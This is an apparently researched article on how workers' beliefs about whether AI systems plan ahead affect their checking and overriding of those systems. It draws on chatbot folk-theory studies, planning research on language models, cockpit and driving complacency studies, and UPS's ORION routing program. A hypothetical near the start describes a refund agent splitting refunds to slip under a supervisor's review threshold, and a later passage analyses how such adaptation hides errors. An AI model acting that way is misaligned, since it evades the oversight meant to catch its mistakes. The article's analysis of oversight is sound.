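# How frontline workers' beliefs about AI foresight affect the way they oversee it

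## What people believe about AI foresight, and what oversight involves

A delivery driver leaves the depot with three parcels and a phone that shows the order of the stops. The nearest address is three kilometres east, but the first stop on the list is four kilometres west. The routing program may have made a mistake, for example because of a misplaced map pin, or the trip west may begin a route that is shorter overall. The phone doesn't show why it chose that order, so the driver has to choose between following the instruction, spending a few minutes looking into it, and going east anyway.

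The choice depends partly on what the driver believes about the program. A driver who thinks it works out the whole route before showing the first stop has a reason to accept a step that looks odd, while one who thinks it picks each stop in turn has a reason to suspect a fault. Nurses, call screeners and dispatchers face a similar choice. They are frontline workers, meaning people who do the operational work that an AI system advises or directs, and who did not build the system. They oversee the system by checking its output, deciding whether to accept that output, and stopping or correcting the system when something is wrong.

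Few researchers have directly tested whether beliefs about AI foresight change how people oversee AI. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on when people accept a machine's advice, field studies of workplaces, and technical work on what AI systems do.

### Folk theories and the kinds of foresight

A folk theory is an informal explanation, built from experience and hearsay, of how a system works and what it will do. The driver's theory might come from a year of watching the routing program, a colleague's complaints and a half-remembered remark from a training day. It may well be right, and it needs only enough detail to give the driver an expectation about the next odd instruction.

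Folk theories about foresight are easy to muddle because the word covers several abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

Forecasting means estimating what will happen, without choosing any action. A hospital program is forecasting when it estimates that a patient has a 12% chance of readmission within a month. A nurse or doctor then decides what to do.

Look-ahead planning means choosing the current step for its effect on later steps. Suppose the driver's third parcel goes to an address 12 km east of the depot. A short-sighted system, one that picks each step on its immediate merits, would always choose the nearest remaining stop. The driver would go 3 km east, 7 km back to the western address, then 16 km to the far one, for a total of 26 km. A route optimiser, a program that searches for the best order of stops, would send the driver west first, with legs of 4, 7 and 9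 km and a total of 20 km. That first leg would look wrong to anyone who judged it without considering the rest of the route.

Anticipating the overseer means choosing steps based on how the person who checks them is likely to react. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps, using other software) might handle refunds for a shop where the supervisor reviews only refunds above £200. If the agent starts to issue two refunds of £150 where it would once have issued one of £300, it has adapted to the check.

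These differences affect how each worker can oversee the AI. A nurse can compare a set of forecasts with what later happened to the patients. A driver needs some idea of the remaining legs of a route to judge the first one. The shop supervisor has a harder problem, because the refunds that reach the review pile are no longer a representative sample of what the agent does.

### What laypeople say about chatbots

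Most research on folk theories of current AI concerns chatbots and the general public. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus-group discussions in which laypeople tried to explain how chatbots such as ChatGPT work. Their theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it produces answers, what characteristics it seems to have, and what users expect of it.

Participants formed these theories by interpreting terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own exchanges with chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. Each method could mislead someone about a system's foresight. A person who takes "machine learning" literally might suppose that the system learns from every correction during a shift. Comparing a chatbot with a phone's autocomplete could make it seem short-sighted, and comparing it with a chess computer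 could make it seem to think many moves ahead.

Li and colleagues conclude that folk theories shape the strategies people develop for dealing with chatbots, which supports the general idea that such beliefs have practical effects. The driver's case is quite different, though, because the participants were laypeople talking about chatbots. They also described their own behavior in focus groups, and the study did not measure how closely anyone checked an answer.

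The words people use are also a poor guide to what they believe about AI planning. *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study in the United States and India by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), found that interviewees lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and fell back on words for human activities, such as "thinking". Someone who says the routing program "thinks" we should go west may have no view on whether it compared whole routes. A researcher who counted every such remark as belief in foresight would greatly overestimate how common that belief is.

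Knowing what a tool produces is also different from knowing how it works. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, in which 86% correctly identified writing and answering questions with text as what chatbots do, but 42% had never used one. The beliefs of those who had never used a chatbot about how it works must rest mostly on hearsay, and some of these people will first encounter an AI system when an employer installs it.

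The disagreement among users that most resembles one about AI foresight appears in research on manipulation. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined how users respond to "dark patterns" in chatbots, which are conversational features that steer or manipulate them. Some participants saw flattering or authoritative replies as attempts to persuade them, while others insisted that the model was merely predicting text. The first group perceived more agency in the chatbot, meaning they were more inclined to see it as having intentions and acting on them. *The Siren Song of LLMs* argues that how people explain these replies affects both how susceptible they are to manipulation and whether they recognise it.

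Perceived agency and belief in look-ahead planning do not always occur together, however. The driver may see the route optimiser as a calculator with no intentions and still believe, correctly, that it works out the whole route in advance.

### What the systems do

A worker's belief about foresight can be true of one system they use and false of another. A typical risk-scoring model weighs facts about a case and returns a number. It has no later steps to prepare for, so a nurse who explains away a strange score as part of a longer strategy is mistaken. A route optimiser, by contrast, compares whole sequences of stops by total distance or time. Ten stops can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so working programs take shortcuts and never examine most of them, but they still compare whole sequences.

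Language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents, are harder to classify. Developers first train them to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and the finished model writes one token at a time. But predicting the next word well can require settling on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. Predicting and writing one token at a time therefore doesn't imply that a model is short-sighted, although that is a natural inference.

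The best-known evidence that models do something like this comes from a study of rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it produced the second line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written this line word by word, without planning ahead, and looked for a rhyme only at the end. To find out whether it did, the team built an approximation of the model that was easier to interpret, made up of "features", which are units of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features had contributed to the last word.

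Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there in the original model, it worked towards "habit" instead and changed the words in the middle of the line to suit. The same kind of intervention at other positions had no such effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the team injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

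This is look-ahead planning, because the model chose "like a starving" to fit how the line would end. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* noted that the result went against the view, common in some circles, that such models are only sophisticated autocomplete. The model may not always plan, however. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they looked at, either because their tools missed the rest or because the model sometimes improvises. They also report that their tracing method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are ones where it worked.

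Later work has argued over what should count. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a lead-up that suits it. They ask for both, and for evidence from intervention, because predictability alone proves little. An observer could foretell the output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 as far ahead as anyone liked, and the program would have planned nothing. (Workers can slip in the same way, taking a system's regular habits for a strategy.)

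Hanna and Ameisen tested openly available Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On sentences like the accountant one, the smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. That model did worse when the researchers suppressed its "accountant" features, and boosting the equivalent features sharply improved models that had failed.

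Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. Altering the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the words before the new rhyme didn't make it easier to reach, so the researchers found no strong sign of backward planning.

Other research finds more evidence of planning in small models. *What's the plan?* (2026) also requires both forward and backward planning, and it reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies a swap test to the same kind of couplet. The test replaces the model's internal state at one point in the text with the state from a run aimed at a different rhyme, and that point counts as an active planning site only if the swap substantially redirects the output. The disagreement is about how far ahead small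 models plan and how strongly the plan shapes the words in between. The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku are strong evidence for the narrower claim that a model trained on next-word prediction can prepare a later word in advance.

All these models are small by the standards of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, and they suggest that training that exposes a model to the consequences of its own poor planning may increase it further. Agents can also plan by writing out a list of steps before they start, which doesn't require a hidden mechanism like the one for rhymes.

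The length of the tasks that AI agents can finish is indirect evidence of planning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the usual measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times human experts on tasks, then estimates the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original measurements showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months. The update added much longer tasks and showed some capabilities still improving exponentially.

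An agent that ignored later steps altogether would struggle as the tasks grew longer. But task length here means the time a person would need, which doesn't show how far ahead the agent looks. An agent could finish a long task by trying things, noticing failures and correcting them.

A time horizon measured on software tasks also does not carry over to every other kind of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, and a horizon of about two minutes for one model making coffee in the real world. Performance was also uneven in the November tests. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, Newsroom America reported, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A dispatcher who reads that AI can complete longer and longer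 projects therefore learns very little about the scheduling tool they use.

### A worked example of one odd step

A small calculation shows why the belief could matter. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose one step in ten is wrong, and wrong steps look odd to the worker 80% of the time. How often right steps look odd depends on the system. If it is short-sighted, a good step usually looks good at once, and only 5% of right steps look odd. If it looks ahead, many good steps have a point that appears later, and 40% of right steps look odd. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an odd-looking step is wrong:

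P(wrong | odd) = P(odd | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ [P(odd | wrong) × P(wrong) + P(odd | right) × P(right)]

Short-sighted system: 0.80 × 0.10 ÷ (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.64

System that looks ahead: 0.80 × 0.10 ÷ (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.18

So the same odd step has a 64% chance of being wrong in one case and an 18% chance in the other. Now suppose that a check takes three minutes and always reveals the truth, and that a wrong step which slips through costs ten minutes. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above three tenths, or 30%. A worker who believes the system is short-sighted will check every odd step, and one who believes it looks ahead will check none. (Steps that look normal fall well below 30% either way, so neither worker checks those.)

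Over 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong, the results are as follows.

| Worker's belief | The system in fact | Steps checked | Wrong steps accepted | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Short-sighted | 125 | 20 | 575 |
| Looks ahead | Short-sighted | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Looks ahead | Looks ahead | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Short-sighted | Looks ahead | 440 | 20 | 1,520 |

In both cases in the table, the worker with the true belief loses less time. A worker who wrongly credits a short-sighted system with foresight loses 425 minutes, nearly all of it to errors that a quick check would have caught. A worker who wrongly believes that a system with foresight lacks it loses 520 minutes, because 360 of the 440 checks turn up nothing. The worker who correctly believes that the system looks ahead accepts all 100 wrong steps, which is the right choice given these times, but a manager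 who counted only missed errors would prefer the worker with the false belief.

The belief makes a difference only because the 30% threshold lies between 18% and 64%. If a missed error wasted an hour, as it easily might in a hospital, the threshold would drop to 5% and both workers would check every odd step. At the 30% threshold, checking odd steps is worthwhile even for a worker who is unsure whether the system looks ahead, as long as they put the chance that it does below about 45%.

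The calculation also holds the error rate fixed, but real workers may not assume it is fixed. Someone who believes a system has foresight may well assume it is more competent generally. If they expect one step in twenty to be wrong, the chance that an odd-looking step is wrong falls below 10%.

An agent that anticipates the overseer also makes oddness a weaker sign of error, because fewer of its wrong steps look odd. Suppose it has adapted so that only 10% of its wrong steps look odd, while 5% of its right steps still do. An odd step then has an 18% chance of being wrong, the same as for the system that looks ahead. But now 90 of the 100 wrong steps look normal. Explaining the odd steps to the worker would help little, while spot checks on normal-looking steps would catch far more errors.

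### The two errors to measure

In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* links people's beliefs about chatbots to two ways oversight can fail. People who overestimate a chatbot's understanding may rely on it too much in areas such as legal advice, while overly sceptical users may ignore help that would have benefited them.

Reliance means acting on an AI's output, whether or not the person claims to trust it. A driver who complains about the routing program all day but follows every instruction is relying on it. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, as with the 20 or 100 wrong steps in the table.

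An override replaces the AI's choice with the worker's own, which is often the purpose of oversight. A mistaken override replaces a better choice with a worse one, as when the driver goes east first and covers 26 km instead of 20. The needless checks in the table are not overrides, because the worker finds nothing wrong and carries on. But workers do not always have three minutes to check a step. A driver who replaced every odd-looking step without checking would remove 80 wrong steps with either kind of system, but would also remove 45 good steps if the system were short-sighted, or 360 if it looked ahead.

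A study has to count the two errors separately, because an overall acceptance rate cannot distinguish them. A worker who accepts everything will never wrongly override an output, but will accept every wrong one. Counting the errors also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Researchers can plant wrong outputs in an experiment, but identifying them in a delivery van is much harder, because once the driver has taken one route, nobody finds out how long the other would have taken.

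## The view that belief in foresight makes people check less

The worry that belief in foresight breeds over-reliance comes mainly from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. The argument is that when a system does things nobody has just asked for, it seems to act with a purpose, so the person overseeing it can explain any odd step as part of a plan. That person will also tend to expect that the system has allowed for whatever comes next. They then check less, or look but don't act, and errors get through.

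The argument depends heavily on how hard such a belief is to shake. If a delivery driver believes the routing program plans ahead, even a plainly bad stop could seem like part of a good plan, and by the time it is clearly a mistake, the driver has already gone to the wrong side of town. Skipping a check can be the right choice, as it was for one worker in the Bayes calculation above, but human-factors researchers argue that people, including experts, also skip checks they should make.

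### Pilots and the flight computer

The early evidence comes from airline cockpits. Boeing 737-300s of the early 1990s carried a flight management computer that did a simple kind of look-ahead planning. The pilots typed in a route with heights and speeds, and the computer worked out a path, including where to start descending towards the airport, and flew it. During the flight, the system switched between modes, each a different rule for controlling the aircraft's speed, height or direction. It switched modes when a pilot commanded it to, but also when the aircraft reached a target or neared a safety limit.

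Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked pilots at one airline to describe times when the flight computer had surprised them, and 135 replied. In 25 reports, pilots said they couldn't picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes couldn't predict or understand what it did to stay on that path. Nine reports described aircraft flying past the point where they should have started descending. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet on a controller's instruction but left the original altitude of 31,000 feet in the computer. By the time they worked out why the aircraft wasn't descending, its speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots, and the computer then brought it down at 6,000 feet a minute to regain the path.

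The researchers then put 20 airline pilots through an hour's simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours' experience of computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Most had little trouble with routine tasks, but they were poor at predicting what the system would do next. Only one of the 20 could give all the mode indications to expect during the take-off run, in order, and five knew the height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available. Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort it at 40 knots. Sixteen described pulling the throttles back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would have pushed the throttles forward again.

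Sarter and Woods also noticed that pilots treated the system somewhat as they would a colleague. Some entered a new target without switching on the mode needed to reach it, and were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. A human co-pilot would have known what the new target was for. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots made this mistake at least once.

In a later report, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) explain why an automated system can seem like a colleague. Surprises are most likely when the system acts without having just been instructed to, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and its displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. They quote a wry definition of a software agent: a program with an interface so hard to make sense of that people can only deal with it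 by imagining "a quirky, but powerful, person". On this account, people see agency in the system because they can't tell what it will do, which is different from believing that it plans well.

The cockpit studies also show how expectation can lead people to miss an error. Sarter and Woods discuss the 1990 airliner crash at Bangalore, where they think a pilot selected a lower altitude without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because the aircraft was that close, the selection also changed the flight mode and put the engines at idle. They suggest that, because the pilot expected no mode change, he may not have watched the mode indicator. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact.

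In Johnson and Pritchett's *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (1995), 12 airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches using a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter created a mode error by triggering a different mode, which holds a chosen vertical speed, and the aircraft began to sink much too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice until the aircraft was well off its path.

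So professionals fail to predict an automated system, treat it a little like a person, and miss its errors. The evidence is much weaker for the middle step of the argument, that people excuse a system's odd actions as part of a plan. In eleven of the survey reports, guidance bars on the display indicated abrupt or unnecessary pitch changes, which made some of those pilots lose confidence in the bars.

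Experienced pilots also avoided the planning part of the system when they were busy. When they were asked to join a new course at low altitude, 13 of the 14 chose a simple mode that responds to direct input, while five of the six trainees chose the one that follows the programmed route. At 29,000 feet, with more time, 11 of the 14 experienced pilots went back to programming the computer. Sarter and Woods attributed most of the trouble to poor displays and gaps in training. The overconfidence they found concerned the pilots' own knowledge, and one pilot remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

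### A car called Iris

*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) reports a driving-simulator experiment with 100 people that looked more directly at what happens when a machine seems to have a mind. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third group had the same car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded voice that gave much the same explanations.

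After a six-minute course, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 on intelligence, awareness of its surroundings, anticipating events and planning a route. The four ratings averaged 2.6 for the ordinary car, 5.9 for the unnamed self-driving car and 7.3 for Iris. Two of the four concern foresight, since anticipating events is forecasting and planning a route is look-ahead planning. But the average doesn't show whether Iris seemed better at these or only smarter and more aware.

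On a second course, another car pulled out and hit the participant's car in a staged accident that almost nobody could avoid. People with Iris stayed calmer than people with the unnamed car, on a measure that combined heart rate with how startled they looked on video. They also blamed their car less. Their stated trust was not significantly higher, but their combined score for stated trust and calmness was significantly higher.

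The measure most relevant to oversight is the share of time people spent looking away from the simulated road, which was 2.7% with Iris, 2.8% with the unnamed car, and 0.1% for people who drove themselves. The name and voice calmed people but didn't make them watch the road less. However, hardly anyone looked away for long, and the drive lasted only six minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that takes an hour to develop. The results support the claim that people trust a car more when it seems to have a mind, but not the claim that this extra trust makes them check less. The participants were also volunteers in a simulator, with no deliveries to make and no jobs at risk.

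### Drivers who saw the obstacle

A test-track study at Volvo, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), gave people longer to get used to a car and had much more alarming results. The participants were 106 Volvo Cars employees whose jobs did not involve developing automated driving. Each supervised a test car as it followed another vehicle around the track at up to 70 km/h. The test car performed almost perfectly for most of the drive. After half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved aside about three seconds before the test car would reach a stationary dummy car or a filled rubbish bag.

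The first 30 drivers had only brief instructions, and their car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven of them took their eyes off the path for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. All of them got reminders if they looked away too long. Sixteen had read a short manual about the car's limits and their duty to supervise it, and the other 60 had half an hour of training that told them the car didn't detect objects in the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 hit the obstacle.

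Most of the drivers who crashed had been looking ahead. All five who crashed after reading the manual had their eyes on the path ahead throughout the last five seconds. Among drivers who had the training, reminders to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help. Nine of the 30 who got reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who got none. "I thought the car would steer away from the bag," one driver explained.

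Drivers who crashed also reported more trust in the car to handle the situation, averaging 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the others. But the drivers gave these ratings after the event, so those who crashed may have reported high trust to explain why they didn't act.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) examined the same 76 drivers again. Those who crashed had generally reacted later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering or braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% had expected the car to act, but 74% of those who avoided the obstacle had also expected it to act or had been unsure.

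Together, these percentages imply that about a third of the drivers who thought the car would or might act hit the obstacle, compared with at most one of the roughly 15 who expected no help. Expecting the car to act therefore looks nearly necessary for a crash but far from sufficient, since most drivers who fully or partly expected it to act dropped that expectation in time.

The setting may have inflated the number of crashes, because the drivers had less reason to brake than a delivery driver on a public road would. A test leader and a safety driver sat in the car, everyone knew it was an experiment, and a few drivers said that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous.

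The same delay appears in newer simulator research. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed but still needed them to watch the road. They made their first relevant manoeuvre later than when they drove themselves, and with less time left before a collision. There was little evidence that they were slower to look at the hazard, and the one difference found may have been due to chance.

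Attention does suffer in other ways. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* reviews evidence that drivers who supervise with their hands off the wheel look less at the centre of the road and at the areas that matter most for safety. But comparisons with manual driving can't separate the effect of drivers' beliefs from the effect of having little to do, since people who don't have to steer might pay less attention whatever they think of the car.

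### Complacency and why experts show it

Human-factors researchers call this kind of failure complacency. The standard account, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, identifies three elements: a person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less often than some standard or optimum requires, and performance visibly suffers, for instance because they miss a fault. Infrequent checking is complacency only if there is reason to think the person should check more often, because someone who rarely checks a reliable system may be dividing their attention sensibly.

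According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears when people have manual work competing for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't cure it. It makes sense that experts are affected, because they have usually watched the system work correctly many times and have plenty of other uses for the attention a check would take.

Looking at a display doesn't guarantee that people will notice a change in it. When Sarter and Woods cut off the signal that guides the final descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the instrument where the indication had disappeared. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, ordinary drivers also admitted to lapses.

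A good record is enough to make people complacent about a machine, even a thermostat, whether or not they believe it has foresight. The Volvo drivers who crashed often said they trusted the car because it stayed steadily in its lane and kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Half an hour of this seems to have outweighed explicit training about what the car couldn't do.

If belief in foresight has an effect beyond that of a good record, it probably does so at two points. When a system is new, it has no record, so a manager's remark that it "plans ahead" may determine how closely people watch it. Later, even if the system has a good record, odd steps should give people a reason to check it again, but a worker who takes those steps for planning no longer has that reason. This second effect is the distinctive claim of the human-factors case, and it would matter most for systems such as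 route optimisers, whose good steps often look odd.

### The fear of betrayal

Seeing agency in a machine might also make people warier of it. *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, a paper in the *Academy of Management Review*, makes this argument, and INSEAD Knowledge sets it out in *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* A tool that makes no choices can break without anyone feeling betrayed. When people believe an AI can think, plan and act, its failures feel more like betrayal, which people dislike enough to hold back some of their trust in advance.

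Giving a car a name, a gender and a voice should therefore raise trust by making the car seem capable and well-meaning, but also lower trust by making a possible failure more painful. The second effect could cancel or outweigh the first. The paper also predicts that people will judge an AI with little apparent agency mainly by whether they trust its designer, and one with a lot of apparent agency by what they think of the AI itself.

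This theoretical model doesn't specify the size of either effect. Iris had exactly the features the model describes, and the gain in trust was larger in that experiment. But Waytz and colleagues studied trust in the car's competence, and people in a simulator have little reason to suspect a car of working against them.

That suggests signs of agency should raise trust when the system plainly serves the worker's own goal, because the only open question is whether it can achieve that goal. A nurse, for example, has little reason to think that an alarm for failing patients serves any other purpose. Signs of agency should lower trust when the worker suspects that the system serves someone else. A delivery driver who believes the company uses the routing program to squeeze in unpaid stops will see an odd first leg as part of a plan and trust the program less. The chatbot users in *The Siren Song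 of LLMs* fit this pattern, since those who perceived more agency also saw flattery as an attempt to persuade them.

Timing probably matters too. Fear of betrayal should have the most influence when a worker is deciding whether to hand over a task at all, whereas complacency builds up over weeks in which nothing goes wrong. The same worker could therefore be suspicious of a system at first and inattentive to it a few months later.

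These are predictions rather than findings, and they assume that people can feel betrayed by a machine much as they can by a person. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* discusses how hard it is to extend ideas about trust between people to machines, and the idea of betrayal may not carry over well. Suspicion may also fail to improve oversight, because someone who fears betrayal may check everything or refuse to use the system without getting any better at spotting wrong steps.

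### What the experiments varied

Neither the experiments on pilots and Iris nor the Volvo study compared people told that a system plans ahead with people told that it only reacts, with everything else held equal. Waytz and colleagues varied how human the car seemed. In the Volvo study, the researchers varied the instructions, reminders and obstacle, and the belief that mattered was that the car would brake or steer away. A car that only reacted to whatever was in front of it could do that too.

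The cockpits did contain a system that planned, and the pilots knew this because they had typed in the targets themselves. But they often didn't know which mode was in control or what would make it change. Their mistakes are therefore good evidence about poor understanding of a planning system, but weaker evidence about the effect of believing that a system plans.

Halfway through the drive, the 16 Volvo employees who had read the manual faced the nearest thing to a test of whether people excuse odd steps. The car drifted slowly into the next lane and, unless the driver steered it back, stayed out of its own lane for 8 to 18 seconds. Six of the 16 did nothing. They may have thought that the car had a reason to change lanes, or that it would correct itself, or they may not have understood that correcting it was their job. Only the first of these would be a belief that the car plans ahead.

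## The view that doubting foresight makes people override good plans

Practitioners of operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like routes, schedules and stock, often complain that workers ignore good plans. Following a good plan sometimes means giving something up early to gain more later. Workers judge the plan one step at a time, so it looks foolish to them when they have to give something up. A driver who believes the routing program doesn't plan ahead expects no later gain from a stop that looks odd, so replacing it seems sensible.

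In the Bayes calculation, wrongly doubting the system's foresight led only to needless checks. Drivers often have no way to check, so the same doubt can lead them to override a good plan.

### The house the van drives past

Suppose a van leaves its depot at km 0 on a straight road. It carries one parcel for a house at km 1 and another for a business at km 3, which it must reach within 8 minutes. Each kilometre takes 2 minutes and each delivery takes 5.

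If a driver stops at the house first, they get there at minute 2, leave at minute 7 and reach the business at minute 11, which is too late. If they drive past the house, they reach the business at minute 6 and deliver to the house on the way back. Both routes cover 6 km and end at the depot at minute 22.

A short-sighted system would stop at the house. A person would understandably do the same, since the parcel is on board, the door is right there, and following the program's order means coming back later. The override doesn't show up in the driver's mileage or finishing time, and only the business is worse off.

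In an otherwise identical case, a road crew has closed the road at km 2 until minute 10, and the driver knows this but the program doesn't have this information. The van can't reach the business before minute 12 whatever the driver does. If the driver goes past the house, the van waits at the barrier for six minutes. Stopping at the house uses most of that time for a delivery.

| Road at km 2 | First delivery | Reaches house | Reaches business | Back at depot |
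|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | House | Minute 2 | Minute 11 | Minute 22 |
| Open | Business | Minute 15 | Minute 6 | Minute 22 |
| Closed until minute 10 | House | Minute 2 | Minute 12 | Minute 23 |
| Closed until minute 10 | Business | Minute 21 | Minute 12 | Minute 28 |

With the road closed, the override saves five minutes and does the business no harm. The driver may be quite sure that the program plans ahead, but also know about the closure, which the program left out. An observer would see the van stop at the same house in both cases, and couldn't tell the mistaken override from the good one without knowing about the road.

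### ORION's first version

The most detailed real case is ORION, the program that tells drivers for the American parcel carrier UPS in what order to make their stops. The main source, *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), was written by five UPS employees, so it is the company's own account of its success, though a fairly frank one.

Before ORION, UPS gave each area a default order of streets called the base route. It taught drivers to follow this order roughly and adjust it using their judgement, since not every street has a delivery every day. The first version of ORION largely ignored this practice and searched for the cheapest order of stops that met the day's delivery deadlines, which is known as the travelling salesman problem with time windows.

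A UPS team followed the resulting routes in a car for several months and concluded that drivers couldn't use them. The order of stops changed from day to day without any pattern. It also took no account of how workers had loaded the van, so drivers would have had to hunt for parcels. Some businesses would have got their deliveries near the end of the day, when the driver was due to collect parcels from them. The maps also often showed customers in the wrong place. UPS halted the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or close the project.

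Drivers who rejected those routes would have been right to do so. The problem was missing information, such as which shelf a parcel was on, rather than a lack of foresight, since the program considered the whole day.

The team then spent months building routes by hand for a single delivery area in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, to work out what made a route drivable. From delivery records they gave each customer a usual range of positions in the route (say, third to tenth). The new version looked for the order of stops with the lowest total of

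travel cost + cost of waiting + penalty for lateness + penalty for serving customers outside their usual positions

The team also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. All these penalties are soft, so the program can still break a pattern when the saving is large enough. Jack Levis, who managed the project, said in *At UPS, the Algorithm Is the Driver* (Rosenbush and Stevens, 2015) that ORION sometimes has to "give up a penny to make the results more stable".

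The consistency rules are a clever way to reduce the number of steps that look foolish when judged one at a time, because nobody has to change their mind about the program, but they couldn't remove all such steps. In July 2016, a reporter for the trade paper Transport Topics rode along on a delivery route and saw a real case like the van example, in which ORION's sequence sent the van past several homes that it would have to come back to. Levis explained in Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* that stopping at those homes might have ruled out a better choice later or put other promised delivery times at risk.

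### What UPS did about disbelief

*Looking Under the Hood* (2016), a case study by the sustainability organisation BSR based on interviews with UPS staff, reported that many people at the company did not believe an algorithm could improve on decades of driving experience. Levis accepted some of the blame. He recalled in *The automation doesn’t replace us. It makes us better* (2014) that in the early days his team would arrive in the morning and announce "here's your planned number of miles", which experienced drivers found dismissive. The team later challenged drivers to "beat the computer" instead. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *UPS expects to save more than 15 million gallons of fuel* reported that the contest with senior drivers also improved the program by helping to identify rules the algorithm needed.

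For managers, the team built a routing game. The player gets a set of customers and deadlines and chooses the next stop. The computer works out the best order for the remaining stops and displays the total cost of the route, and a player who dislikes the result can undo the choice and try another. In the van example, the game would show the late delivery as soon as someone picked the house, which is information a driver lacks at the kerb. Transport Topics noted that the handheld device of the time showed drivers only the sequence of stops, although they could preview a map of the route at a kiosk before leaving.

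Holland and colleagues report that UPS instead demonstrated ORION to drivers, each of whom had to take two simulated rides in their own van before being required to follow the program. On these rides, drivers could see the van pass a house and then see what it gained by doing so. The rides were part of about six days of work on each route, during which trainers also corrected the maps and, as Rosenbush and Stevens describe, rode with the driver to find out what ORION was getting wrong. Because drivers were learning about the program while it was being improved, nobody can tell which of the two changed their behavior.

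BSR found that the UPS team also took care at first to keep every part of the system easy for drivers to understand. As drivers came to trust it, the team added optimisations that were more efficient but less intuitive.

UPS judged how well a new site was doing by how often drivers followed ORION's route. Performance had dropped sharply at some early sites after the deployment team left. BSR attributes the drop to local managers who still compared drivers' results with their past results rather than with the best possible route. It could also mean that some drivers had followed ORION mainly because a trainer was sitting beside them.

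Like any overall acceptance rate, the share of plans followed counts good overrides, such as a stop at the house when the road is closed, as failures.

### The savings

UPS reported that ORION cost $295 million to build and deploy and had saved $320 million by December 2015. It expected full deployment to save 100 million miles and $300 million to $400 million a year. Spread over 55,000 drivers working 250 days a year, 100 million miles is about seven miles per route per day, which is consistent with the six to eight miles that BSR reports. Holland and colleagues report that a UPS finance group with no stake in the project checked the estimates.

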